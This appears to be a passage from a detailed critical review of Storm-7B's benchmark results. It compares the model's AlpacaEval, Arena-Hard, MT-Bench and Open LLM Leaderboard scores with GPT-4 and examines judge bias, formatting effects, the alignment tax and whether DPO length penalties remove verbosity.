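By that standard, the first round of training helped, raising the score from 13.0% to 22.1%. The next two rounds added 21 points to the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 but made no measurable difference on Arena-Hard, where the score fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this. They write only, and correctly, that iLR-DPO "consistently outperforms iDPO in these benchmarks".

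The same two rounds without the penalty seem to have done harm, because the unpenalized model ended 4 points below the one-round model. This supports the penalty, and it is slightly surprising because the judge on Arena-Hard also tends to favor longer answers. LMSYS found that telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible made its answers 28% longer and raised its score from 23.2% to 29.9%. Telling it to be chatty made the answers 10% longer, but the score was only 23.9%. Added detail raised the score much more than added chat, so a model that repeats itself at length would gain little. It may also lose more, because a long answer to a technical question has more places for a mistake, and LMSYS observed that GPT-4 Preview marks an answer down heavily for an error that leads to a wrong result.

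### Testing the phrase "GPT-4 level"

Liu and colleagues write that their method brings a 7-billion-parameter model "to the GPT-4 level". Readers can check this claim directly against the leaderboard LMSYS published in April 2024, two months before Storm-7B came out.

| Model | Arena-Hard | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 82.6% | 80.8 to 84.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (January 2024) | 78.0% | 75.8 to 80.4 |
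| GPT-4 (March 2023, baseline) | 50.0% | none |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 41.1% | 38.6 to 43.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9% | 35.7 to 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 23.3% | 21.1 to 25.6 |
| Starling-LM-7B-beta | 23.0% | 21.1 to 25.2 |
| Storm-7B | 20.7% | not reported |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 20.6% | 18.1 to 22.4 |

GPT-4 Preview has no score because it is the judge, but it would probably score close to the January 2024 version, since people ranked the two about equally on Chatbot Arena. Storm-7B scores far lower. It is about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17 points behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which it beats by 20 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. It is also no better than Starling-LM-7B-beta, its close relative trained with PPO.

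The Bradley-Terry formula makes scores on the two benchmarks comparable. The LC win rates imply that the judge would prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answer to Storm-7B's about 55% of the time, while the Arena-Hard scores imply 95%.

The second figure probably exaggerates the gap. *WildBench* (2024), the paper behind another chat benchmark, lists ratings from human votes on difficult English prompts in Chatbot Arena. Starling-LM-7B-beta had 1,111 points and GPT-4 Turbo had 1,251. On this scale, a lead of $D$ points corresponds to a win probability of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, so people would prefer GPT-4 Turbo about 69% of the time. The two models' Arena-Hard scores imply 94%. Some exaggeration is expected because Arena-Hard uses harder prompts and gives heavy losses extra weight. If people rated Storm-7B about as highly as Starling, its nearest relative, it would lose roughly seven in ten comparisons with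 GPT-4 Turbo on difficult prompts, which is respectable for a model of its size but below GPT-4 level.

### MT-Bench

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) introduced MT-Bench as a test of longer conversations. Its 80 questions cover eight categories, and each question has a follow-up, so a model writes 160 answers. The judge grades every answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. The original judge was GPT-4. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 Preview because they considered it more accurate, so their scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard. They also give no score for any GPT-4 model under the new judge, so their MT-Bench results can't test the claim of parity.

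Storm-7B has the highest MT-Bench score of the four models and is the only one that improved on the starting model. This is the best result for iLR-DPO outside AlpacaEval 2.0, but MT-Bench is small. Li and colleagues computed 95% intervals for 20 well-known models, from Llama-2-70B-Chat to GPT-4 Turbo. The intervals did not overlap for only 22.6% of model pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard and 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

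If single grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a guess, the average of 160 grades has a standard error of 0.2, and two models must differ by about 0.55 for the gap to be statistically significant. Storm-7B's lead of 0.43 over the starting model would then not be significant, and its lead of 0.61 over the unpenalized model would be, though only just. Storm-7B does score higher than the unpenalized model on both benchmarks, and also in LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

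### Easy prompts and hard ones

Part of the gap between AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard must come from the prompts. Li and colleagues compared pairs of models of different strength and found that the stronger model won more often on prompts with more points. Both models can meet an easy request, so presentation may decide the verdict. AlpacaEval 2.0 consists mainly of simple instructions, so a small model with well-presented answers can do well there.

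Most people don't usually ask for programs that count faces. AlpacaEval 2.0 may be the more relevant test for someone who wants a recipe or a polite email.

Another small model shows the same discrepancy. SimPO is a form of preference training that scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and its developers applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct. The tuned model reached an LC win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval, against 34.4% for the much larger Llama3-70B-Instruct. *WildBench* tested both on difficult requests from real users, with a judge that follows a checklist of five to ten questions written for each task. The larger model scored 60.4 and the smaller one 53.9, though the smaller one did about as well on requests for information and on creative writing. According to the paper, AlpacaEval underrates the larger model because of the benchmark's choice of tasks and weak judging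 prompt.

Storm-7B's Arena-Hard result also looks worse next to the SimPO model's. SimPO raised its starting model's LC win rate by 21.8 points and its Arena-Hard score by 13.2 points, from 20.6% to 33.8%. Rounds 2 and 3 of Storm-7B's training brought almost the same gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 but none on Arena-Hard. Preference training can therefore improve a small model's answers to hard questions, though these two rounds did not. The cause is hard to identify because the starting models and training data both differ. One clue is that Storm-7B's score on a test of school mathematics fell over the same two rounds.

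Later evidence on iterative DPO is mixed at best. *DRIFT* (2025) applied it to Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 48.7 on WildBench's tasks before training, 48.8 after one round and 48.5 after two. When the preference pairs came from real users' feedback, the score fell to about 46. The paper's own method reached 51.7, so the model could still improve. But researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a stronger starting point than openchat-3.5-0106.

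### A reward model and a judge with the same taste

GPT-4's rankings guided Storm-7B's training, and GPT-4 Preview then judged the finished model. If GPT-4 favors a certain tone or layout, the reward model will have learned to favor it too, training will have produced more of it, and the judge will have rewarded it. No step in this process would reveal whether people share that preference. AlpacaEval's website warns that GPT-4 may favor models that give longer answers and models fine-tuned on GPT-4's own outputs, and the length correction addresses only the first of these biases.

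Judges in general show this bias, and it can be large. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites the results of the second version of Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The top seven models all came from OpenAI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, only slightly ahead of OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, although human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro 1st and GPT-4.1 mini 34th in September 2025. The paper uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead, as the benchmark's developers recommend.

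The effect looks milder with GPT-4 Preview as the judge. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Preview's ranking of models on the first Arena-Hard with the ranking from human votes. On average, OpenAI's models stood 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. When they averaged in the verdicts of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's models stood 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and Anthropic's 0.4 places higher.

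Dubois and colleagues addressed the worry about AlpacaEval in particular by having three different models judge the same answers, always against GPT-4 Preview's.

| Judge | Score of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Score of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Score of Mistral Large | Score of Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 19.3% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.7% | 20.5% | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| Mistral Large | 28.9% | 34.3% | 45.5% | 47.5% |

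All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both rated GPT-4 Preview's answers above their own. *WildBench* also reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar rankings when using its checklists. This is decent evidence that a GPT-4 judge doesn't simply favor related models.

This evidence supports Storm-7B less than it seems to. The claim of parity rests on a 50% win rate, and the win rates in the table vary a lot with the judge. Mistral Large gains 13 points when it judges itself, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 loses 10 when Claude 3 Opus judges. Shifts of that size would put Storm-7B anywhere from about 41% to 63%. The five models also differ widely in strength, so a change of judge is unlikely to change their order. And none of them is, like Storm-7B, a small model trained against a reward model built on GPT-4's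 rankings.

Starling-LM-7B-beta was trained on GPT-4's rankings, but LMSYS found that it scored lower on Arena-Hard with GPT-4 Preview as the judge (23.0%) than with Claude 3 Opus (45.0%). One would expect the reverse if the GPT-4 judge favored models trained on GPT-4's rankings. Most of the difference is probably due to Claude 3 Opus being more lenient in general, since it raised Yi-34B-Chat's score by about as much and tended not to rate any answer much worse than another. Claude 3 Opus also agreed less well with human voters, so its higher score is not a reason to rate Starling more highly.

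Anyone could test whether Storm-7B's score stays near 50% by running AlpacaEval 2.0 on its answers with judges from other companies, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Lists, bold text and other formatting

Surface features other than length can also sway a judge. The regression behind the LC win rate has no terms for lists, headers or bold text, although Dubois and colleagues note that one could add them. Chatbot Arena added such terms to its model of human votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes a Bradley-Terry regression whose four extra features are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages.

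| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | none | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | none | none | none |

A one-unit lead in length, on the regression's normalized scale, raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. A one-unit lead in lists raises it to 51%. If length is left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

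The rankings changed more than these small formatting coefficients suggest. Claude 3 Opus moved from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS corrected for length alone and to 8th when it corrected for formatting alone. With both corrections, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell from 6th to 18th. Many models had similar scores, so a small adjustment could move one past several others. LMSYS also warns that these results are correlations. A worked solution is longer and more structured than a bare answer, and it may be better for that reason.

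Li and colleagues tested model judges more directly. They gave one model different instructions about style and had GPT-4 Preview judge its answers on Arena-Hard. Markdown is the notation chat models use for lists, headings and bold text.

| Model and instruction | Average tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, none | 606 | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, as much Markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9% | 34.9% |
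| Llama-3.1-70B, no Markdown | 522 | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, none | 729 | 78.6% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, as much Markdown as possible | 793 | 74.5% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no Markdown | 574 | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, as much detail as possible | 1,035 | 80.0% | 71.2% |

Llama scored 7 points lower and Gemini 17 points lower with plain text, though those answers were also shorter. Using more Markdown than usual brought no gain, so the judge seems to penalize answers that lack normal formatting rather than reward extra formatting. After style control, which applies the same four-feature regression to the judge's verdicts, asking for more detail no longer helped, and no instruction beat the default. But Gemini's plain-text answers still trailed by 13 points. Either the correction misses part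 of the bias or Gemini writes worse answers when it can't use Markdown.

If Storm-7B's starting model formatted its answers plainly, training could have raised its LC win rate by several points by teaching it ordinary layout, and those points would look like an improvement in quality. Iterative DPO has increased bold text and lists in other experiments. One of Liu and colleagues' sample answers, about the moon, is a numbered list with a bold heading for each item. But nobody has published formatting counts for Storm-7B or its starting model, so the size of this effect is unknown. Automatic judges have even given high scores to answers with no content.

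*RLBFF* explains that Arena-Hard's official software estimates the coefficients for style control from whatever judgements are on the user's computer. Two teams with different collections of judgements can therefore get different scores for the same answers, and *RLBFF* reports differences of around 8 points. The LC win rate avoids this problem because its length coefficient depends only on the model being tested.

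### Independent evaluations

No chat evaluation of Storm-7B from outside the team turned up, whether judged by people or by a model. The Arena-Hard leaderboards from LMSYS and from Li and colleagues don't list it, so the 20.7% comes from the developers' own run. The main results in *WildBench* include Starling-LM-7B-beta but not Storm-7B, which came out the same month. Storm-7B's community page on Hugging Face listed three threads: an automated submission of leaderboard results, a discussion of the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, and a request for another file format.

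Liu and colleagues report no human ratings either. The nearest substitute is the human vote on Starling-LM-7B-beta, which scored 1,111 points, slightly below Llama3-8B-Instruct's 1,144. Storm-7B might do better than Starling, since it was trained with a different method and a penalty on length, or worse, since its Arena-Hard score is 2.3 points lower than Starling's. A few hundred blind comparisons between Storm-7B and GPT-4 Preview would show whether people also rate the two as tied, as GPT-4 Preview did.

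## Tests with fixed correct answers

Liu and colleagues tested Storm-7B on six tests with answer keys, where a judge's taste can't affect the score. They were looking for an alignment tax, a loss of ability on other tasks caused by preference training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had used the term for losses on standard language tests. Storm-7B's average was only 0.9 points below its starting model's, but it lost 6.2 points on school mathematics and 4.5 on a test of common sense.

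### The first Open LLM Leaderboard

The six tests made up the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked open models. Liu and colleagues ran the tests after every round of training.

| Test | Task | Starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (Storm-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 66.30 | 66.72 | 69.03 | 69.11 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible ending for a short text | 82.82 | 80.37 | 78.86 | 78.29 |
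| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 63.59 | 63.04 | 61.37 | 61.47 |
| TruthfulQA | Prefer true answers to popular misconceptions | 52.52 | 55.06 | 57.89 | 57.57 |
| Winogrande | Choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence | 80.66 | 80.43 | 80.58 | 80.03 |
| GSM8K | Solve arithmetic word problems | 72.02 | 73.69 | 66.41 | 65.81 |
| Average | | 69.65 | 69.89 | 69.02 | 68.71 |

In five of these tests, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer to a question, rather than having the model write one. In four of them, the most probable answer counts as the model's choice. In the fifth, TruthfulQA, the score is the share of probability assigned to true answers.

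Unlike the other five tests, GSM8K has the model write out its own solution after seeing five solved examples. The software then compares the final number with the answer key. A habit of writing more or less could therefore directly change the score only on this test.

### Is the degradation significant?

Liu and colleagues report "no significant degradation", but say that performance fell on mathematics, rose on TruthfulQA and changed little elsewhere. Their model card repeats the first statement and omits the drop in mathematics. The paper's abstract lists the leaderboard among the benchmarks on which Storm-7B "excels", although its average there is lower than the starting model's.

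The number of questions in each test gives a rough idea of which changes could be due to chance. The errors in the last column below are calculated as if the two models' scores were independent. The true errors are probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions.

| Test | Questions | Change, start to round 3 | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1,172 | +2.8 | 1.9 |
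| HellaSwag | 10,042 | −4.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | −2.1 | 0.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +5.1 | at most 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | −6.2 | 1.8 |

The claim is wrong in the statistical sense for three of the six tests. The losses on MMLU and GSM8K are more than three standard errors, and the loss on HellaSwag is about eight. The gain on TruthfulQA is probably real too, while the changes on ARC and Winogrande could be due to chance.

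Whether a drop is "significant", in the sense of large enough to matter, depends on the use. A two-point drop on MMLU would be hard to notice in conversation. On GSM8K, Storm-7B solves about 868 problems, compared with 950 for its starting model, so it makes 22% more mistakes. The starting model is therefore the better choice for help with arithmetic.

Calling the other changes minor also understates them. HellaSwag fell by almost as much as TruthfulQA rose, and Liu and colleagues present that rise as an improvement in truthfulness. These changes are hard to see in the average because gains totaling 7.9 points on two tests offset much of the 13.5 points lost on the other four.

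Storm-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 33 points during training, while its scores on knowledge tests fell slightly and its arithmetic got worse. A broad increase in knowledge therefore can't explain why the judge preferred its answers more often after training.

### Why mathematics fell in round 2

The GSM8K score rose by 1.7 points in round 1, which is within the margin of error, and then fell by 7.3 points in round 2. Round 2 introduced the length penalty, but it also used the model's own answers instead of Nectar's and ranked them with Starling-RM-34B instead of GPT-4. Because all three changes were made at once, it isn't possible to tell from the scores which of them caused the drop.

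The penalty is a plausible cause because writing out the steps helps a model solve arithmetic problems. Suppose the model writes two solutions to a problem, and the reward model prefers the more careful one, which is 50 tokens longer. Under LR-DPO, this pair starts the round with a weight of 0.27. If the reward model had preferred the shorter solution, the weight would have been 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the extra steps improved the solution.

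However, answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 became only slightly shorter in round 2, which is weak evidence that the model began skipping many steps. They became longer again in round 3, yet the GSM8K score didn't recover. Each GSM8K prompt also includes five solved examples, and the model may match their length regardless of how long its chat answers are. But the length of chat answers may be a poor guide to how the model writes out a calculation.

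Training on the model's own answers could also do harm, because nothing in the process checks the arithmetic. Suppose that a model solves 72% of problems and, for simplicity, that its two attempts at each problem succeed or fail independently. Both attempts are then right 52% of the time, both are wrong 8%, and exactly one is right 40%. The ranking can teach the model to prefer correct arithmetic only in that last group, and only if the reward model scores the correct attempt higher. In the other pairs it rewards presentation, and when both attempts are wrong, training still raises the probability of one wrong solution relative to the other. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the share of pairs that can teach correct arithmetic is probably below 40%.

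But iterative training does not always lower math scores. In *From Lists to Emojis*, offline and iterative DPO scored nearly the same on math. This makes it somewhat more likely that the length penalty or the particular reward model lowered Storm-7B's math score, though one experiment with a different setup is weak evidence.

Another possibility is that the format of the model's answers changed. Scoring software for GSM8K commonly looks for the final number after a marker used in the solved examples. A model that answers more conversationally might reach the right number but present it differently and get no credit. Storm-7B's weights are public, so someone could check this by reading a hundred of its answers that were marked wrong.

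Round 3 kept the same penalty, reward model and source of answers. The GSM8K score fell by only another 0.6 points, about 8 problems, while the LC win rate rose by another 8.4 points. If each round of penalized training did similar damage, the GSM8K score should have fallen much further in this second penalized round, so most of the harm seems to have come with the switch.

GSM8K results for the version trained without the length penalty would best show whether the penalty caused the drop, but Liu and colleagues report only chat results for it. If that version also lost about 7 points in round 2, the penalty would be mostly ruled out as the cause, whereas if its score stayed near 73, the penalty would be the likely cause. They haven't released that model, so anyone outside the team would have to repeat the training to test it.

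The penalty can't explain all the losses, because HellaSwag had already fallen by 2.5 points in round 1, before the penalty began. Some loss on HellaSwag is unsurprising, since it measures the probability a model assigns to ordinary descriptive text, and preference training shifts probability toward the style of a chat assistant. Ouyang and colleagues also saw HellaSwag scores fall.

### Different scores for the same model

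Benchmark scores also depend on who runs the test. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* gives the leaderboard's scores for openchat-3.5-0106, and Hugging Face's *openchat 3.5 0106 32k* reproduces a table by the model's developers. Every row below is for this same model.

| Who ran the starting model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 63.59 | 52.52 | 72.02 |
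| Hugging Face | 65.04 | 51.90 | 68.16 |
| OpenChat's developers | 65.8 | 61.0 | 77.4 |

The averages over six tests are close, at 69.65 for Liu and colleagues and 69.30 for Hugging Face. This is partly by chance, because Liu and colleagues' lower score on MMLU offsets their higher score on GSM8K. The developers' scores on TruthfulQA and GSM8K are higher than both, presumably because they prompted the model differently.

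The 3.9-point gap on GSM8K is more than half the loss that Liu and colleagues report. Subtracting Storm-7B's 65.81 in their paper from the starting model's 68.16 on the leaderboard gives a loss of only 2.4 points, while subtracting it from the developers' 77.4 gives 11.6. The best estimate is the 6.2-point loss within Liu and colleagues' own table, provided they tested all four versions of the model in the same way. Their paper doesn't give the software version or the prompt format, so another team could well find a somewhat larger or smaller loss.

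### The second Open LLM Leaderboard

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the six tests with harder ones and ran the submitted models itself. An automated account added Storm-7B's scores to the model card on July 18, a month after Liu and colleagues last edited it. Unlike Storm-7B's other scores, these don't come from its developers.

An enlarged copy of the starting model, openchat-3.5-0106, is a good substitute for it. Pretergeek's *OpenChat 3.5 0106 10.7B 48Layers Appended* describes this copy, which has 16 extra layers and no further training. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. Pretergeek set the relevant weights in the new layers to zero, so they add nothing, and the enlarged model should give practically the same answers as the original. A second copy with only four extra layers supports this, since Hugging Face's *OpenChat-3.5-0106_8.11B_36Layers-Interleaved*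 lists an average of 22.47 for it, compared with 22.55 for the larger copy, and the same score on IFEval.

| Test | Task | Storm-7B | Enlarged copy of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check | 34.24 | 59.61 |
| BBH | Solve varied reasoning puzzles | 32.33 | 24.06 |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve hard competition problems | 5.97 | 6.80 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 7.72 | 7.61 |
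| MuSR | Reason over long stories, such as murder mysteries | 14.63 | 11.78 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions with up to ten options | 23.55 | 25.44 |
| Average | | 19.74 | 22.55 |

The scores look low partly because the leaderboard rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing gets 0. Storm-7B's 7.72 on GPQA means it answered about 31% of the four-option questions correctly. Its average of 19.74 therefore isn't comparable with the 68.71 on the first leaderboard.

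Taken at face value, the table shows a much larger alignment tax than the first leaderboard did, and nearly all of it comes from IFEval. Without that test, Storm-7B would be ahead by 1.7 points on average. The MMLU-Pro result fits the earlier decline on MMLU. The mathematics scores, about 79 of 1,324 problems solved compared with 90, are too close to show which model is better.

### The gap on IFEval

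*IFEval* has around 500 prompts with instructions such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. A program checks whether the answer complies, so a pleasant tone or a tidy list doesn't earn credit. A real loss of 25 points would be a serious failure for a chat model, and a judge that compares general quality might miss it.

The length penalty could cause some failures of this kind, because it applies even when a user asks for at least 400 words. But Storm-7B's answers on AlpacaEval are about 50% longer than its starting model's, so it's hard to see how excessive brevity could account for a loss this large.

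The chat template is a more likely explanation. A template wraps the prompt in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and Storm-7B learned to answer prompts in that form. Without the markers, a chat model may continue the prompt like an ordinary document instead of answering it. The leaderboard recorded whether each model used the template. In a copy of the results table on Hugging Face, the enlarged versions of openchat-3.5-0106 all ran with it, but Storm-7B's setting is unknown.

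Storm-7B's scores look like those of a model run without the template. Three other chat models based on Mistral-7B, one of them trained with DPO, scored between 50 and 58 on IFEval with the template. Parissa3/test-model, a 7-billion-parameter model with the same architecture, ran without the template and scored 38.8 on IFEval and 32.8 on BBH, close to Storm-7B on both. This is only suggestive, because test-model is a merge of other models and may simply be worse at following instructions.

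Storm-7B's 8-point gain on BBH also suggests that training did not damage the model as badly as its IFEval score implies, since such damage would probably hurt its performance on reasoning puzzles too. Pretergeek also made two versions of openchat-3.5-0106 that did behave differently from the original, one altered to handle longer texts and the other moved onto a newer Mistral model. Both ran with the template, and they fell to between 37 and 40 on IFEval and to 11 or below on BBH. A difference in prompt format could push the two scores in opposite directions, because BBH is scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, and a template that sets up a conversational reply can distort those probabilities.

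Since IFEval needs no paid judge and both models are public, a rerun with the template switched on would be cheap. A score near 60 would mean that Storm-7B follows checkable instructions about as well as its starting model, while one near 34 would be the largest drop in performance from its training found so far.

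## Do length penalties remove verbosity or hide it

Storm-7B's answers are just over a third as long as those of the model trained without the length penalty, and their length-controlled win rate is somewhat higher. The penalty may have removed verbosity by training the model to write better answers in a given space. Or it may have hidden verbosity by keeping the token count down while the model still favored long text or padded its answers in ways that a token count can't detect.

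If the penalty removes verbosity, penalized answers should be better than unpenalized ones of the same length, and the model's learned preference for length should weaken. If the penalty hides verbosity, that preference should persist and lengthen the answers again wherever the penalty is too weak, or the padding should change form. For example, two 300-word answers about brake pads get the same penalty even if one gives every step and the other omits a step to fit in a friendly opening and a closing summary. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift from one bias to another "reward bias substitution".

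Both hypotheses can be partly true, since a penalty might put an end to endless repetition and leave needless introductions alone.

### Park and colleagues' experiments

Park and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries, with and without the penalty. They sampled 256 answers from each model and had GPT-4 compare each one with the chosen answer in the dataset.

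The penalty made answers much shorter at the same $\beta$. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 usually favors longer answers, so a shorter answer that wins equally often is probably better for its length. This is evidence that the penalty removes verbosity rather than hiding it.

Their best-known result, a lead of 15 to 20% over equally brief models trained at a high $\beta$, is harder to interpret. The figures are probably percentage points, because with 256 answers per model, two win rates must differ by about 7 points for the difference to be significant at the 90% level. A model trained at such a high $\beta$ writes short answers because it has barely changed from its starting point, so it has learned little of anything from the preferences. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the penalized model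 would compare with an unpenalized one that had learned as much.

Park and colleagues also tracked two dialogue models, one trained with the length penalty and one without, over two epochs. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the unpenalized model's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate peaked. After that, its answers kept growing and it drifted further from the reference model, but its win rate did not rise. The penalized model's answers hardly grew, and its win rate rose steadily. By the end, it won more often than the unpenalized model, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the drift. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly learns to write long answers, which score well with the judge, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. If so, the penalty changes what the model learns as well as shortening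 its answers.

The strength of the penalty in the summary runs is unclear, because Park and colleagues give values of 0.2 and 0.5 in one passage but 0.02 and 0.05 in the appendix. The larger values are probably misprints, in which case the penalties for summaries were at most ten times those for dialogue.

The effect may also depend on the data. In a small test on general instructions with Microsoft's Phi-2, the penalty reduced the average length only from 276 to 269 and raised the MT-Bench score from 6.48 to 6.50.

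### Implicit reward on the model's own answers

The same experiments contain the main evidence for hiding, which concerns the implicit reward. For a given answer, this is a sum over its tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The implicit reward is high for answers that training made more likely, so it is a record of what the model learned to prefer.

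In theory, the penalty lowers this reward by $\alpha$ for each token and so offsets the raters' bias toward length. Park and colleagues found roughly this pattern on the answers in the dataset, and under a strong penalty the correlation between reward and length became negative. But on the models' own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward, for both penalized and unpenalized models.

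The figure suggests that the penalty removed the preference for length only on text like the training data, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. The figure measures the share of variation in reward that length explains, not the size of length's effect. If the penalty halved the reward for each extra token and all other variation in reward also halved, length would explain the same share as before.

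The other reason is the formula. When a model writes its own answer, it mostly picks tokens that training made more likely, so each token adds a positive amount to the sum on average. That average is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the token, which is never negative. If each token adds 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens has an implicit reward of about 1 and one of 300 tokens has about 3, even if training never favored length. Answers in the dataset come from other writers, so their implicit reward doesn't automatically grow with length in this way. Some of the 30 to 46% is probably an artifact of this effect. Park and colleagues could have measured it by training a model on pairs of equally long answers and checking how far length still explained its implicit reward.

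A remaining preference for length matters more in iterative training than in offline training, because each round starts with any bias left by the previous round.

A separate reward model ranked Storm-7B's answers, so the implicit reward didn't determine which ones were preferred. Even so, the length penalty seems to have offset the pressure toward longer answers without eliminating it. Answers grew by about 6% in round 3 under an unchanged penalty, and Starling-RM-34B still picked longer answers than average in best-of-n sampling. Those longer picks also had a higher LC win rate, so some of the extra text was probably useful.

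### Tests of the penalty by other teams

Two groups other than the Storm-7B team have compared the penalty with plain DPO in offline or single-round training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tested it in four settings in *SimPO*, and Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, tested it in six in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. The second group's AlpacaEval 2.0 results are below, with average tokens per answer in parentheses. The scores aren't comparable with Storm-7B's because the judge was a newer GPT-4 Turbo.

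| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO (length penalty) | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 6.7% (266) | 7.6% (198) | 7.3% (246) | 10.4% (208) |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 26.4% (471) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama3-8B, base | 12.6% (235) | 12.2% (155) | 10.0% (194) | 16.8% (144) |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 39.1% (374) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 10.2% (204) | 8.8% (168) | 12.1% (181) | 12.1% (155) |
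| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 35.1% (430) | 40.9% (356) |

The penalty shortened answers by 5 to 34% in the six settings in the table, but MT-Bench scores fell in five of them. Across all ten settings, the LC win rate rose in seven and fell in three, for an average gain of 0.7 points. If the penalty removed verbosity, answers should be better at equal length, but these gains are too small and irregular to be strong evidence of that. The shorter answers are not clearly worse, though. Storm-7B's gain of 5 points is larger, but without a penalty its answers would also have been far longer than any in the table.

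### Penalizing length when building the pairs

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* introduced DICE, the form of iterative DPO that subtracts a length penalty from the reward before labeling the answers. Because the implicit reward ranks the answers, its preference for length directly affects the training data. Without the penalty, the best of 16 answers to each prompt averaged 1,031 characters more than the worst. With a penalty of 0.023 per character, the best answers averaged 21 characters fewer than the worst.

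*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* also reports one round of training with no deduction, this deduction, and twice this deduction. The starting model was zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model based on Mistral-7B that had already been trained with DPO. In half of the runs, the researchers mixed the new pairs with an equal number from the dataset used in that earlier training.

| Training pairs | Deduction per character | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters |
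|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | none | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| New only | 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| New only | 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |
| Half new, half old | none | 15.9% | 19.1% | 2,600 |
| Half new, half old | 0.023 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 1,848 |
| Half new, half old | 0.046 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 1,185 |

The first two rows are the best evidence in any of these experiments that length penalties remove verbosity. Answers became 18% shorter, yet the raw win rate rose by 4 points even though the judge tends to favor longer answers. That is hard to explain unless the answers got better. After two rounds, the score on Arena-Hard had also risen from 10.2% to 18.5%, with a Mistral AI model as the judge instead of GPT-4.

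Doubling the deduction undid most of the gain. The LC win rate adjusts for length, so the drop suggests that the model had begun to leave out useful material, although the estimate is less reliable for answers this short. A penalty can therefore remove padding up to some point and useful material beyond it. The paper reports only 0.02 per token for Storm-7B, so nobody knows whether that penalty is past this point.

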